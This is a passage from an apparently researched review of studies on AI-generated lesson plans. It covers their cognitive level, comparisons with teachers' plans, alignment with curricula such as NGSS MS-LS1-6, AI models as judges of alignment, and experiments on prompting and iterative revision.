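Liu had five chatbots each write three one-hour lessons on the electromagnetic spectrum for mixed-ability high-school classes. The prompts were much more detailed than those in the civics study and asked for demonstrations, assessment, a closing reflection and support for different abilities. Software then matched the verb in each learning objective to a Bloom level. Between 69 and 84 per cent of each model's objectives were at "remember" or "understand", and none were at "create". At the "analyse" level were 29 per cent of the objectives from Anthropic's Claude and 26 per cent of those from the Chinese model DeepSeek, although Liu calls higher-order verbs extremely rare.

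That looks better than the 10 per cent in the civics plans, but Liu's figure measures objectives rather than activities, and Trust and colleagues did not rely on the chatbots' verbs. Liu's sample is also only 15 plans on one topic. Liu lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models but dates the plans to June 2025, before either was released, so the date or some of the model names must be wrong.

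Factual accuracy seems to have improved. Liu found omissions but no false statements in the 15 plans. An earlier study by Powell and Courchesne, which Liu reviews, found factual errors and invented resources in ChatGPT's first-grade science lessons.

Journals publish slowly, so a recent paper may test an older model. *A comparison of lessons planned by different publicly available large language models* (Meixner, Tristram and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4o, which was about two years old by then. Each model received the same prompt for a lesson on the basketball layup. Experts in physical education rated the plans on 28 criteria, and the median rating was 3 out of 5, "acceptable", in 64 of the 84 cases. The three plans differed on only two criteria. One lesson per model is thin evidence that the models are interchangeable, but the middling ratings are consistent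 with plans that are rarely wrong and rarely distinctive.

Experts see differences between AI lesson plans when they compare them side by side. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of AI tutoring for the GRE (an American exam for admission to graduate school), ranked models using reviewers' judgements of pairs of lesson plans on matters such as which concepts to prioritise and how to divide the time. Reviewers judged practice problems separately, and the AI tutors whose problems they preferred tended to be the ones whose answers students disputed least, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the whole test. Planning revision for a fixed exam is a narrower job than planning a term for 30 children, so the ranking of lesson plans might not carry over.

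The best recent evidence on sameness in AI output comes from mathematics questions and essay feedback, not lesson plans. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (November 2026) compared leading models' output with human-written work on both tasks and found that the models' work covered a narrower range. The study has the human baseline that the civics study lacked. It also measures variety across many outputs, which a score for a single plan can't capture. A mathematics question may be good on its own, but a pupil who gets the same kind of question all year may still miss a good deal.

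### Blind comparisons with human plans

Studies that do include human plans get different results depending on whose plans they use. *Connecting Feedback to Choice* (Sarkar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared AI plans with a high standard of human work, using mathematics lessons by professional curriculum designers from open collections such as Illustrative Mathematics. Between March and July 2024, 16 educators with more than ten years' teaching experience compared 529 pairs of plans without knowing the source of either. The AI plans came from GPT-4 with a prompt written for the task, and from LLaMA-2-13b, a smaller model that the researchers had trained further on expert lessons.

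The educators preferred the designers' plans to GPT-4's in 58.7 per cent of judgements. The human plans did best on the main activities, winning 67 per cent of comparisons, but GPT-4 won about 60 per cent on the closing activity. In their comments, the educators praised the human plans for discussion between pupils, well-organised group work, and support for pupils with disabilities or those learning in a new language. They often described the AI plans as neutral on support, meaning that the plans excluded nobody but offered no targeted help.

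The educators clearly preferred the human plans for elementary school, but for high school they chose the LLaMA plan over the human one in 59 per cent of comparisons, though there were only 65 such pairs.

The models wrote each lesson for a specific request, whereas a search program picked the closest existing human lesson, which may have fitted less well and so scored lower. Two of the seven authors work for Hensun Innovation, a company that received a federal small-business grant towards the research, so they may have had an interest in good results for AI, although the overall result favoured the human lessons.

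Kessner and Kaka used a lower standard, comparing ChatGPT's lesson plans with those of student teachers in the last semester of their training. Ten teacher educators with doctorates in the field reviewed six high-school social studies plans, three by each on the same topics, without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's plans scored higher for clarity, matching assessments to objectives, and including inquiry, although reviewers often called the inquiry formulaic. The student teachers' plans were uneven, but some went deeper, with primary sources and complex questions.

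In a companion article for teachers, *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*, Kessner and Kaka add that the student teachers' plans were more responsive to context. That makes sense, because the student teachers wrote their plans for classes they were teaching. With only six plans, one unusually good or bad plan could have changed the result.

In *Music teachers' labeling accuracy and quality ratings of lesson plans* (Cooper, 2026), 56 music teachers tried to tell ChatGPT's lesson plans from human ones and rated their quality. According to a summary in *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), a paper about a chatbot for teacher education, the teachers struggled to tell the two apart but rated the human plans higher, and they judged the plans by how specific they were and how much classroom knowledge they showed. Cooper's study first appeared online in May 2024, so it tested an early version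 of ChatGPT.

Together, these studies rated the AI plans of 2024 above beginners' plans for organisation but below professional designers' plans for what pupils do during most of the lesson. None compared the AI plans with an ordinary experienced teacher's everyday plans, the comparison most schools would care about.

### What the tools do well

AI lesson plans most reliably score well on structure. Lin, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, had GPT-4o write 15 short lessons for training mathematics tutors. The practice scenarios in all 15 had the right structure, but only one lesson had authentic references, even though the researchers had put relevant articles in the prompt. The evaluators also found the feedback in the lessons generic. Kessner and Kaka likewise found sound outlines with weaker details.

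The tools also produce a formatted plan in seconds, although a teacher still has to read it. They are a good source of ideas, too. Trust and Maloy told Klein that teachers could ask for ten ways to teach Shays' Rebellion, or submit their own plan and ask for 15 ways to improve it. That advice fits the evidence on homework, where a list with one demanding idea was more useful than a finished lesson with none. It is also compatible with the evidence on the sameness of the output, because ten ideas may all be new to one teacher even when thousands of others receive much the same ten.

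### Product reviews

Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed MagicSchool, Khanmigo's teacher assistant, Curipod and the Gemini assistant in Google Classroom as whole products, including the risks that arise after a tool has written the plan. It rated the whole category a "moderate risk". Its reviewers found that many of these products make it too easy to send material to pupils without review, and that new teachers may lack the experience to judge the output. They also found one-sided views presented as fact.

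Their most serious finding concerned behaviour plans, which set out how a school will respond to a struggling pupil. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the tools recommended more punitive measures for hypothetical pupils whose names suggested they were Black. This probably happens for the same reason that the tools produce generic lessons, which is that they have almost no information about the pupil and fill the gap with associations from their training text.

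A later review, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), gave a "high" risk rating to the version of Gemini that Google offers to schools for both teachers and pupils. One of its criticisms was that Gemini treated a sixth grader the same as a high-school senior.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* mainly advises teachers to plan lessons from the curriculum their school already has. It recommends uploading existing lesson plans and curriculum guides before asking for anything new, and checking that the result connects with earlier and later lessons. Its reviewers also worry about losing the sequence that a published course provides. The studies in this section couldn't have detected that problem because they scored each plan by itself. A teacher could collect 30 plans with good marks and still have a poor term's work, with one topic covered twice and another that depends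 on knowledge nobody had taught.

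## Studies that check AI output against a national curriculum

A term's lessons can cover every topic in a national curriculum and still not meet it, because the curriculum also sets what pupils should do with an idea, how far they should take it and what they should have learned first. Researchers who check alignment have to compare a plan with all of these requirements, which takes much longer than comparing topic headings. Few have done this thoroughly, and their results depend a great deal on whether the model's prompt included the official text.

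### One topic, several standards

The Next Generation Science Standards cover photosynthesis or its groundwork at three stages, so a lesson plan headed "Photosynthesis" could fit any of them or none. In grade 5, pupils argue from evidence that plants get the material for growth chiefly from air and water, according to the California Department of Education's *Science (CA NGSS) Standards*. In middle school, they write the explanation of photosynthesis that MS-LS1-6 requires. In high school, they use a model, such as a diagram or a chemical equation, to show how photosynthesis turns light energy into stored chemical energy (NGSS, *HS-LS1-5 From Molecules to Organisms*).

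Frameworks also differ between countries. In England, pupils aged 11 to 14 must know the reactants and products of photosynthesis and a word summary of it, so a lesson on the word equation covers much of the requirement. The same lesson would not cover most of MS-LS1-6, although both documents include the topic for roughly the same age. Full alignment means that pupils do the required thing with the required idea, to the required depth, at a point in the course when they are ready for it.

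### A generic plan beside MS-LS1-6

The California Department of Education's *MS-LS1-6 From Molecules to Organisms* is a 2019 guide for the people who write the state's science test. It divides the standard into a scientific practice, core ideas, a concept that applies across the sciences, and a limit on what tests may cover. It also lists common misconceptions.

The table compares these parts with a generic grade 8 plan, which is invented but follows the pattern that Trust, Chen and their colleagues found in real plans. It opens with a question about what plants need, then presents the equation on slides with a short account of the light-dependent reactions. Pupils label a leaf diagram and write the equation on an exit ticket.

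| Part of MS-LS1-6 | What it requires | What the generic plan does |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Pupils construct an explanation from valid and reliable evidence, which can include their own experiments | Pupils copy an equation and label a diagram. They have no data to explain |
| Core idea: matter | Plants, algae and many microorganisms make sugars from carbon dioxide and water, release oxygen, and use or store the sugars | The equation names the substances, but pupils never work out where a plant's mass comes from or what happens to the sugar |
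| Core idea: energy | The reaction needs an input of energy, such as sunlight | "Sunlight" sits above the arrow, where pupils can mistake it for another ingredient |
| Crosscutting concept | The transfer of energy drives the movement of matter within a system | The lesson stops at the leaf and leaves out the animals that depend on plants for food and oxygen |
| Assessment boundary | Tests leave out the biochemical mechanisms | The slide on light-dependent reactions spends time on those mechanisms |
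| Common misconceptions | Some pupils think that plants take in everything they need through their roots, or get energy from the soil | Pupils are likely to answer the opening question with "soil", and the plan never comes back to it |

The plan contains no false statements and fits the topic. Typing "MS-LS1-6" at the top would change none of the entries in the right-hand column. The boundary applies only to tests, so a teacher may still explain the light-dependent reactions, but in a 45-minute lesson that would leave her less time for the explanation that the test does cover.

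A better plan would start from evidence, such as Jan Baptist van Helmont's seventeenth-century willow experiment. He grew the tree in a pot for five years and found that it gained about 74 kilograms while the soil lost about 60 grams. Pupils could use his figures to rule out soil as the main source of the tree's mass, and their own pondweed results in bright and dim light to explain the role of energy. They would need further evidence about carbon dioxide, because van Helmont concluded that the mass came from water alone. The exit ticket could ask where the willow's mass came from and how the pupils know.

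Some of the mismatch is with neighbouring lessons. NGSS's *MS-LS1-6 From Molecules to Organisms* links the standard to ideas about chemical reactions, and pupils who don't yet know that reactions rearrange atoms will struggle to trace matter through a plant. In NGSS's *MS.Matter and Energy in Organisms and Ecosystems*, the next standard, MS-LS1-7, covers how organisms break food down and rebuild it into new molecules, so a plan that sets respiration as an extension task would overlap with that lesson. The grade could also be wrong, because the middle-school standards cover grades 6 to 8 together and states arrange them differently. California's preferred sequence puts MS-LS1-6 in grade 7.

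The New Jersey Department of Education's guide to its science standards includes "evidence statements", which list the measurable things pupils must do to fully meet each standard. Checking a plan against such a list would catch most of the mismatches in the table, but researchers have mostly checked AI plans with looser methods.

### What the checks found

The most favourable result comes from Turkey, where two science educators asked GPT-4 for inquiry-based plans on "matter and its nature", a strand of the national curriculum for grades 5 to 8. They listed 19 topics in the strand, gave the model the grade, teaching hours and official learning outcomes, and rated the plans themselves on a five-point scale. The plans scored highest (4.81) for how well activities and assessment matched the outcomes, and lowest (2.86) for feedback to pupils. Liu, who reviews the study, also notes a lack of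 support for pupils of different abilities.

GPT-4 had the outcomes in its prompt, so the high mark shows that it could write plans to fit outcomes it was given, but not that it knew the Turkish curriculum. One of the published plans also has problems that a general mark for alignment could hide. Its official outcome requires ten- and eleven-year-olds to find the melting, freezing and boiling points of pure substances by experiment. The plan suggests chocolate as a pure substance, though it is a mixture and softens over a range of temperatures. The plan also covers the effect of air pressure on boiling, which the outcome doesn't mention. The researchers reported only average marks, but they judged that the content of all the plans matched the objectives.

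Teachers who had to supply the curriculum themselves were less satisfied. Chua, Sathasivam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the benefits and challenges of AI-driven lesson planning*, collected written reflections from 14 trainee chemistry teachers in Malaysia who had each used ChatGPT to plan a lesson. The lessons had to follow the DSKP, the national curriculum and assessment standards, and several trainees reported a mismatch between the DSKP and ChatGPT's output. One wrote that "if we do not specify correctly", ChatGPT might include orbital hybridisation in a plan for the earlier school certificate, although Malaysian pupils meet this account of how atoms form bonds only at pre-university level. Another said that even a good idea had to be checked against the DSKP.

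Hybridisation is the kind of error that the assessment boundary in MS-LS1-6 is meant to prevent. The science is correct and on topic, but the lesson goes too deep. Chua and colleagues did not score any plans, so their study can't show how often this happens, and they don't say which version of ChatGPT the trainees used. In Turkey, Filiz, Kaya and Adiguzel (2025), in *Teachers and AI*, found curriculum misalignment among the difficulties that 66 teachers at one private school described during a 14-week course on AI. This is also a report of teachers' experience, not a measurement.

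Liu reports that a 2024 study by Baytak found the opposite fault when it checked 18 plans by ChatGPT and Gemini against New Jersey's standards. The plans, for grade 7 mathematics, science, literature and social studies, had clear objectives and sensible sequences, but the objectives were narrower than the state's and the plans rarely referred to any standards. A model can therefore cover less than one framework requires and more than another does, as one would expect if it bases its plans on a typical version of the topic.

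Liu measured how closely the objectives in the 15 physics plans matched the high-school standards on waves. Software converted each sentence into numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity from 0 to 1. The models averaged between 0.06 and 0.11. Liu's scale treats anything under 0.20 as weak, although Liu later calls the result moderate. Low scores were almost inevitable because Liu averaged over several standards, including one on how technological devices use waves, and no single lesson would cover them all. The method also rewards similar wording, so a plan's score would barely depend on whether it gave pupils any evidence to explain.

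None of Liu's prompts mentioned a country or a set of standards, yet all three of Claude's plans, two of Grok's and one of ChatGPT's cited codes from the American Next Generation Science Standards. The phrase "Grades 9–12" in the prompts may have suggested an American class. Liu wrote the paper in Hong Kong, where a teacher would have had to notice the American codes and replace them.

Liu also cites a 2024 study by Lee and Zhai as showing that trainee teachers' AI-assisted plans only partly matched the standards. Lee and Zhai analysed plans by 29 Korean trainees for science lessons in which pupils would use ChatGPT, and judged mainly how well the plans combined the tool with the science and the teaching. The study is weak support for Liu's claim because it did not test whether a chatbot can write plans that follow the Korean curriculum.

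### AI models as judges of alignment

Careful checking is slow, so several teams have tried to automate it. They started with human-written materials because they needed lessons that experts had already judged. *SciEval* contains 273 lessons from American science programmes, each rated on 13 criteria from EQuIP, a rubric for judging materials against the Next Generation Science Standards. To produce the 3,549 ratings, two trained coders took the scores from official reviews of whole units, worked out which applied to each lesson, and recorded the supporting evidence.

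The task is hard enough that the coders' agreement on an initial 29 lessons was only 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After two meetings to settle the decision rules, they reached 0.72, and later 0.86.

The models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the experts' scores was 0.04 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 0.06, on a version of the scale that penalises large errors more heavily. Both rarely gave a low score or recognised that a lesson contained no evidence on a criterion, so they would have been poor at spotting a plan that failed the standard. Both were small models even when tested, and teachers can now use far stronger ones.

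Larger models did better in *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 12 respected science units on nine EQuIP criteria and gave written reasons, and two experts said whether they agreed. On average, the experts accepted 69.6 per cent of the scores and 86.1 per cent of the reasons. They accepted 87 per cent of Gemini's scores but only 37 per cent of Claude's.

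Those percentages probably overstate Gemini's accuracy. The team had chosen only high-quality units, and Gemini gave them an average score of 2.96 out of 3. A model that gave nearly everything full marks would look accurate on such a sample, but it would be useless to a teacher who wanted to know whether a chatbot's plan met the standard. Claude's average was 2.18, which may have been too strict for these units. The sample included no poor lessons, so the study can't show which model would be better at identifying them.

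The experts also disagreed with each other, most of all on physical science, where their kappa was about 0.29. In one lesson, grade 3 pupils built sculptures that balanced on a point. Using the same rubric, one expert scored the lesson 3 because pupils predicted, tested and revised their own ideas. The other scored it 1 because nothing prompted pupils to use ideas such as force, and called it closer to arts and crafts. If experts can differ that much about a published unit, a single alignment score for an AI plan deserves some suspicion, whoever gives it.

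Narrower criteria are easier to automate. A language model should rarely make mistakes applying Learning Commons's test for a standard's exact wording, but the generic photosynthesis plan would pass that test if someone pasted the standard under its title.

### Why models miss the framework

The way standards are written partly explains the weak alignment. A standard is often one sentence, and much of its meaning comes from the accompanying notes, the limits on what is assessed, and the standards before and after it. A prompt that gives only "grade 8" and "photosynthesis" includes none of this. It also omits what the class has already covered, which a model can't learn through better training.

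Other explanations are inferences about training. Training data probably contains so much common lesson material that the tools produce generic plans and miss how a particular framework treats a topic. This would explain why the objectives in the New Jersey check were too narrow and the Malaysian chemistry content was too advanced.

Ministries also revise their curricula. The Turkish researchers cited the 2018 science curriculum, but *Examination of the 2024 Türkiye Science Curriculum in terms of Engineering Integration* (2025) analyses a newer one. A model may have been trained on documents about both and could mix them unless the teacher names the year, but none of these studies tested for that. England's government has also announced a revised national curriculum, to be taught from 2028. For several years, there will be far more material online about the old version.

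Language is another plausible cause. Many countries publish their frameworks only in their own languages, which make up less of a model's training text than English does. None of the studies tested the same model on comparable English and non-English frameworks, so they can't separate the effect of language from that of how much people have written about each curriculum. The trainees in Chua and colleagues' study complained that the output was at the wrong level, which could happen in any language.

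A model may also have learned a standard's code without learning what the standard requires. In Liu's study, Claude named specific physics standards in every plan, but its objectives scored low for similarity to them. This is only weak evidence because Liu's measure is crude. Kane's mediocre results in mathematics, from codes alone, also suggest this.

### Giving the model the curriculum

The simplest remedy is to paste the standard into the prompt, and the Turkish result suggests that this works for matching objectives, activities and assessment. But the one-sentence version of MS-LS1-6 includes the practice and the main idea and leaves out the boundary, the misconceptions and the links to other grades. The state's test guide or evidence statements would supply much of that. The teacher still has to find the right document and recognise when the model repeats the standard's words in the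 objectives but writes a lesson about something else.

Retrieval saves her the search. However, many retrieval systems rank passages with the kind of similarity score that Liu used, and the grade 5, middle-school and high-school standards on photosynthesis use similar vocabulary. A search based on similarity alone could return the wrong standard, and the model would then write a lesson that matches that standard but is for the wrong age. Filtering by grade would remove many of these errors if the state teaches the standard in the grade listed in the software.

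Machine-readable standards reduce the risk further. Software stores each standard as a separate record with its code, exact wording and grade, so it can look up MS-LS1-6 directly instead of searching for similar text. American states increasingly publish their standards in CASE, a shared format from the education-technology body 1EdTech. Learning Commons's database adds the links between standards that teachers such as Kane care about. Someone has to build and update these records, though, and in many countries the framework exists only as a PDF. The links also describe the official order of ideas, which may not match where a class is after missing two weeks of lessons.

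Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model itself through extra training on chosen examples. In *SciEval*, training a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the coders' ratings raised its agreement with them from 0.16 to 0.26. But the model's evidence for its scores resembled the experts' evidence less often, with the share falling from 36 to 28 per cent.

*SciEval* describes an earlier project that trained a model on more than 100,000 lesson plans, using features of good planning that did not correspond to educational standards. Such training can teach a model what a country's lesson plans look like without teaching it what the curriculum requires. The model's knowledge of the curriculum also stops at the date of the examples, whereas a tool that uses retrieval needs only the new document when the ministry revises the curriculum.

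### Oak's Aila

Aila, an AI lesson assistant that Oak National Academy launched in September 2024, relies on a library of finished lessons. According to *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*, teachers and subject experts wrote those lessons and checked their quality. NFER, an English research foundation, produced the document to recruit schools for a randomised trial of Aila in autumn 2025.

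A teacher gives Aila the subject, age group and lesson title. Aila searches Oak's library for similar lessons and can offer one as a starting point. It then drafts the learning outcome and the smaller steps towards it, followed by the knowledge pupils need beforehand, key words and likely misconceptions. The quizzes, explanations and practice tasks come later. The teacher can change each part before Aila moves on to the next, so she can correct a misjudged outcome before it shapes the worksheet.

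Vetted lessons contain details that a curriculum framework leaves out. England's curriculum requires a word summary of photosynthesis but doesn't include likely misconceptions or suitable practice questions. An Oak lesson has an expert's version of both, and because it belongs to a planned unit, it also gives some information about sequence. A model that drafts from such a lesson is less likely to include pre-university material.

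Aila's output also reflects Oak's decisions. For secondary science, the national curriculum sets content for a three-year stage and leaves the order to schools. Oak had to choose an order, so if a school teaches cells after photosynthesis, some lessons will rely on knowledge its pupils don't have. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own curricula, so Aila's grounding fits them less well. Tools elsewhere, including Shiksha Copilot in India and a planning tool tried in Turkey, apply the same principle to other frameworks.

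NFER's document describes Aila as designed by Oak to produce lessons that match the national curriculum. To show how often Aila meets this aim, outside researchers would need to check its finished lessons against the curriculum, ideally including lessons on topics for which Oak's library has no close match.

### A "fine-tuned" assistant in Germany

Koenig's (2024) master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, *Fine-tuning for Lesson Planning*, compared ChatGPT-4 with Didacticus, a specialised assistant from the German company fobizz. Koenig gave nine German teachers two weeks to plan a lesson and make a worksheet with ChatGPT-4, then to do the same with Didacticus, and interviewed them afterwards with their chat records on screen.

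Didacticus was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with a long hidden instruction, written by a teacher, on how to structure lesson plans and worksheets. The thesis calls it fine-tuned, but fobizz had not trained a model. In the terms used for other products, Didacticus was a template-based assistant. The instruction mentioned curricular goals and educational standards, but its detailed guidance covered formats and teaching methods, and the tool did not use any German state's curriculum.

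The teachers generally preferred Didacticus. They found its plans more concrete, liked having them in a table, and said the plans took less work to adapt. The two least experienced teachers, who had taught for two and five years, valued a column of suggested things to say in class, while the more experienced teachers paid it little attention. One teacher asked both tools for a handout in simpler German for language learners, and only Didacticus produced one.

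Teachers had several complaints about both tools. Some thought the plans were too teacher-centred or too full for one lesson. A mathematics teacher found that Didacticus described the right method for a task and then gave the wrong answer. Most of the teachers planned from their state's curriculum. The assistant's developers had aimed for curriculum alignment, but the curriculum was missing from the tool, and some teachers asked for a way to upload their school's version for it to use.

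Every teacher in the comparison used ChatGPT before Didacticus, so some may have written better prompts by the time they reached Didacticus. Fobizz sponsored the thesis and gave participants a six-month subscription, although Koenig and the company agreed on ethical guidelines in advance. The study is decent evidence that a good hidden instruction makes plans easier to use, which fits Chen and colleagues' result on student agency. It provides little evidence about curriculum alignment, because nobody compared the plans with a curriculum.

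### When the model has the whole framework

Teachers no longer have to choose which page of the curriculum framework to paste into an AI tool. *SciEval* lists input limits of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) for GPT-4o-mini and one million for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, even those small models could take in a subject's entire curriculum document.

A model can have room for a document and still use it poorly. In *SciEval*, the lessons averaged about 5,900 words, and the small models struggled to find the relevant evidence in them. The prompt that explained the standards least gave the best results on most measures. A long framework could have overwhelmed such models. Current models handle long documents much better, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if a teacher uploaded the DSKP to a chatbot today.

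None of these checks gave a current model a whole curriculum framework. A proper test would have a model write one unit of lessons with the framework and another without it. Teachers who know the curriculum, but not which unit is which, would then check the practice, depth and order of each lesson. The test should also include units written by ordinary teachers, because they misread standards too.

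Errors of wording and level should become rare once the model is given the curriculum's limits, as the Turkish plans suggest for outcomes stated in the prompt. The model will still lack a teaching order wherever the framework doesn't set one. For example, an English school can upload the whole national curriculum, but that document doesn't specify whether its pupils learn about photosynthesis at 11 or at 14. The school's own scheme of work does, and only the teacher knows how far the class has got through it.

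## Experiments on prompting: one request versus repeated revision

A teacher can tell a chatbot how far her class has got, but she may not think to do so until she reads a plan that assumes something else. Likewise, she has no reason to mention that the lab is free only on Thursdays until a draft sends her pupils there on a Tuesday. This is an example of what Schön called back-talk, and it is the main reason to doubt that one request and one reply suit lesson design. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but they have also found that language models often do worse in long conversations.

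### One lesson over four turns

The following conversation is invented. It is about the Tuesday photosynthesis lesson for the class that ran the pondweed experiment.

The teacher sends the ten-word request and gets the usual plan, which opens by asking what plants need and ends with the photosynthesis equation on an exit ticket. She can imagine her pupils answering "soil" to the opening question, and the rest of the plan doesn't address that answer. She now knows what the lesson should be about.

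In her second message, the teacher changes the goal to having pupils explain where a tree's mass comes from. The model rewrites the objective and adds van Helmont's willow experiment, but pupils still have to give the equation on the exit ticket. A new goal has to carry through to every activity and to the assessment, and she can't assume the model has done this.

She then asks the model to rebuild the activities and the exit ticket around the explanation and to have pupils use evidence. The new plan is coherent, but it has pupils set up pondweed under lamps, which they did last week and can't do without the lab. The timetable first becomes relevant in the third turn.

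In the fourth message, she pastes in last week's results to replace the experiment and asks for a lesson of exactly 45 minutes. The new plan fits the time, but she notices that it has no evidence about carbon dioxide. She has to supply some or leave it for Thursday, and either choice changes her plan for the week.

An experienced teacher would probably have mentioned the misconception and the pondweed in her first message, and a stronger model might have corrected the exit ticket without being asked. But even a good teacher using a good model would find it hard to see the gap in the evidence before the parts of the lesson were drafted.

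In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith found that engineers who saw an example before starting a design tended to copy its features, including its flaws, an effect they called design fixation. Accepting an AI tool's first lesson plan may also have this effect on a teacher, who will adjust the timings of an activity she would never have chosen herself. None of the experiments below measured this in teachers, so it remains a plausible extension of the work on engineers.

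### Putting more detail into one prompt

If a single request fails only because it leaves things out, a longer request should fix the problem. Dornburg and Davin (2024), in *To what extent is ChatGPT useful for language teacher lesson plan creation?*, tested this on GPT-4. They wrote five prompts for a 45-minute beginners' Spanish lesson about a Costa Rican restaurant, each adding to the one before. They ran every prompt ten times, in a new chat each time, and checked the 50 plans for 25 components that their university expects from trainee teachers.

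| Prompt | What it added | Mean score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class size, level, lesson length and three objectives | 20.1 |
| 2 | A reference to ACTFL's proficiency guidelines, an American scale of language ability | 21.2 |
| 3 | A lesson plan template to fill in | 19.8 |
| 4 | An instruction to address as many of ACTFL's standards as possible | 19.6 |
| 5 | A checklist of the components the plan should include | 21.6 |

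Scores did not rise steadily as prompts became more detailed. The overall difference between prompts was only just statistically significant, and no pair of prompts differed reliably. Dornburg and Davin cite a similar result from a study of physics materials, which found no significant difference between simple requests and more elaborate prompting methods.

The template lowered the scores because it called the opening activity a "hook". The trainees it was written for would have learned what a hook is for, but ChatGPT apparently took the word to mean something for the teacher to show. It kept proposing a quick video of a Costa Rican restaurant, which didn't draw on anything the students already knew, and the average mark for the warm-up fell from 2.5 out of 3 to 1.4.

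The prompt with the checklist produced the highest average score, but the plans were marked against that same checklist. Chen and colleagues' instruction on student agency had the same advantage. Even with the checklist, only half of the plans asked students to compare their own culture with Costa Rica's, and none of the 40 plans from the other prompts did.

Identical prompts gave very different plans. Scores for the first prompt ran from 16 to 23, and scores for the fifth from 20 to a perfect 25. Some plans from the first prompt met exactly the same criteria as plans from much longer prompts. Regardless of the prompt, plans occasionally used methods that language teachers have largely abandoned, such as having students rehearse a scripted dialogue. A teacher who sends her request once gets one plan from this range and can't tell whether it is a good one. She could ask for three versions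 and pick the best without any follow-up conversation, but she would have to be able to recognise it.

The experiment provides less evidence about very short requests, because its first prompt already gave three objectives, a class size and a level, whereas most of the teachers whom Trust and colleagues consulted wrote one broad sentence. Adding detail probably helps most between that sentence and Dornburg and Davin's first prompt, though merely adding "highly interactive" did little for the civics plans. Dornburg and Davin's rubric recorded whether a component was present, so a plan with an exit ticket on the wrong goal could still have scored well. Current models would probably score near the top of such a checklist. Their plans still vary from run to run because the models choose words partly at random, but the variation may now be in which activities they pick.

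Liu arranged the same information in three prompts, following the popular formulas TAG, RACE and COSTAR. TAG sets out the task, audience and goal, RACE begins by giving the model a role, and COSTAR adds headings for style and tone. The average reading difficulty of the plans varied little between formulas, from 12.4 to 13.1 on an index of American school grades, but widely between models, from 8.6 for DeepSeek to 19.9 for Claude, which is well beyond undergraduate level.

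Liu recommends RACE because its plans left out slightly fewer expected facts and came slightly closer to the wording of the standards. But each model wrote only one plan per formula. Dornburg and Davin's plans varied so much under an unchanged prompt that differences this small could easily be chance, so teachers can probably ignore the acronyms.

### What follow-up messages fix

In both of those experiments, the researchers used only the first reply. Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, recorded what teachers do when they can send follow-up prompts. Seven middle-school mathematics teachers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to rewrite problems from the Illustrative Mathematics curriculum around their pupils' interests. They produced 143 problems with 558 prompts, an average of 3.9 prompts and about four minutes per problem. Researchers watched over Zoom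 and asked the teachers to explain what they were doing.

Many of the follow-ups dealt with faults visible only in a draft. One problem involved half a coin. In another, ChatGPT changed a plane to a car but kept a speed that was illegal for a car. A shopping problem included curtain rods, so the teacher asked for something that seventh graders would buy, and ChatGPT switched to posters. Teachers also objected to a scenario that tracked a person's weight. It would be hard to write a first prompt that ruled out all of these.

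In the most common kind of follow-up (105 of 415), the teacher supplied a particular name or brand, such as telling ChatGPT to call the video game Mario Kart. In Shulman's account, this tailoring is the teacher's job. Sometimes teachers asked ChatGPT to choose something popular with the age group, and the researchers suggest that teachers who know less about an interest may check such choices less critically.

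Pupils rated about a third of the problems on a scale of one to five. The ratings were low, with averages near 2.5, and seemed to peak for problems that had taken three to five prompts. Walkington and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory. Harder problems may need more prompts and also appeal less to pupils. That could explain the dip after five prompts but not the lower ratings for problems that took only one or two. The study had no comparison group, and the teachers were trained, paid and observed, so they may have revised more carefully than they would at home.

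Even these few turns took a lot of time. At four minutes a problem, one alternative version of a ten-problem assignment takes 40 minutes. The team had hoped that teachers would write four versions of each problem but soon found this untenable. A lesson plan also has more parts than a word problem, and more of them have to change when the goal changes.

### Routines and tools that build in revision

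*Persona, Break Glass, Name Plan, Jam (PBNJ)* (Faith, Zaugg and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven educators, five of them trainee teachers at the University of Toronto, spent 14 weeks trying AI on their own lessons. They began with One Big Prompt, a long template covering objectives, earlier learning, timings and individual pupils' needs. The plans looked well organised but were often impossible to teach. One recommended a standing desk for a child in an outdoor lesson. Another allowed ten minutes for everyone in the class to present their ideas, discuss them and summarise. Nicole, one of the trainees, wrote that the plans felt like the first lesson on a topic even when she had described the earlier lessons.

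The group replaced the template with a four-step routine. First, the teacher asks the chatbot to act as a critical friend (the persona). Second, she sends a short request, which the group compared to breaking the glass in an emergency. Third, she writes her own outline of the lesson and asks what the outline lacks. Fourth, she and the chatbot go back and forth for several rounds, which the group called jamming. The third step is a sensible guard against fixation, because the teacher commits to an outline before the chatbot has written a full plan and then revises her own design.

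Nicole used the routine to plan a photosynthesis lesson for a combined grade 5 and 6 class, in ten messages. She used ChatGPT's idea of a story about a world without plants, discarded three video links that were broken or irrelevant, and rewrote a passage that would have frightened some of her pupils. In her sixth message she said she was ready to go, but she then made two of her better decisions. In the seventh she replaced a group investigation with three plants to pass round, and in the eighth she realised that the plants could stay in the classroom for the whole unit.

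ChatGPT offered little criticism, however. It gave useful suggestions on her outline, but when she dropped the investigation it agreed and listed the lesson's achievements again. The finished plan also still had a fault after ten messages. One of its goals is for pupils to explain why photosynthesis matters to life on Earth, but pupils can choose between drawing the process, putting a diagram in order and adding gestures to it. None of these would show whether they can explain why it matters. The group was studying its own practice, and nobody independent compared the lessons from the two methods, so the evidence that jamming works better is the participants' own judgement.

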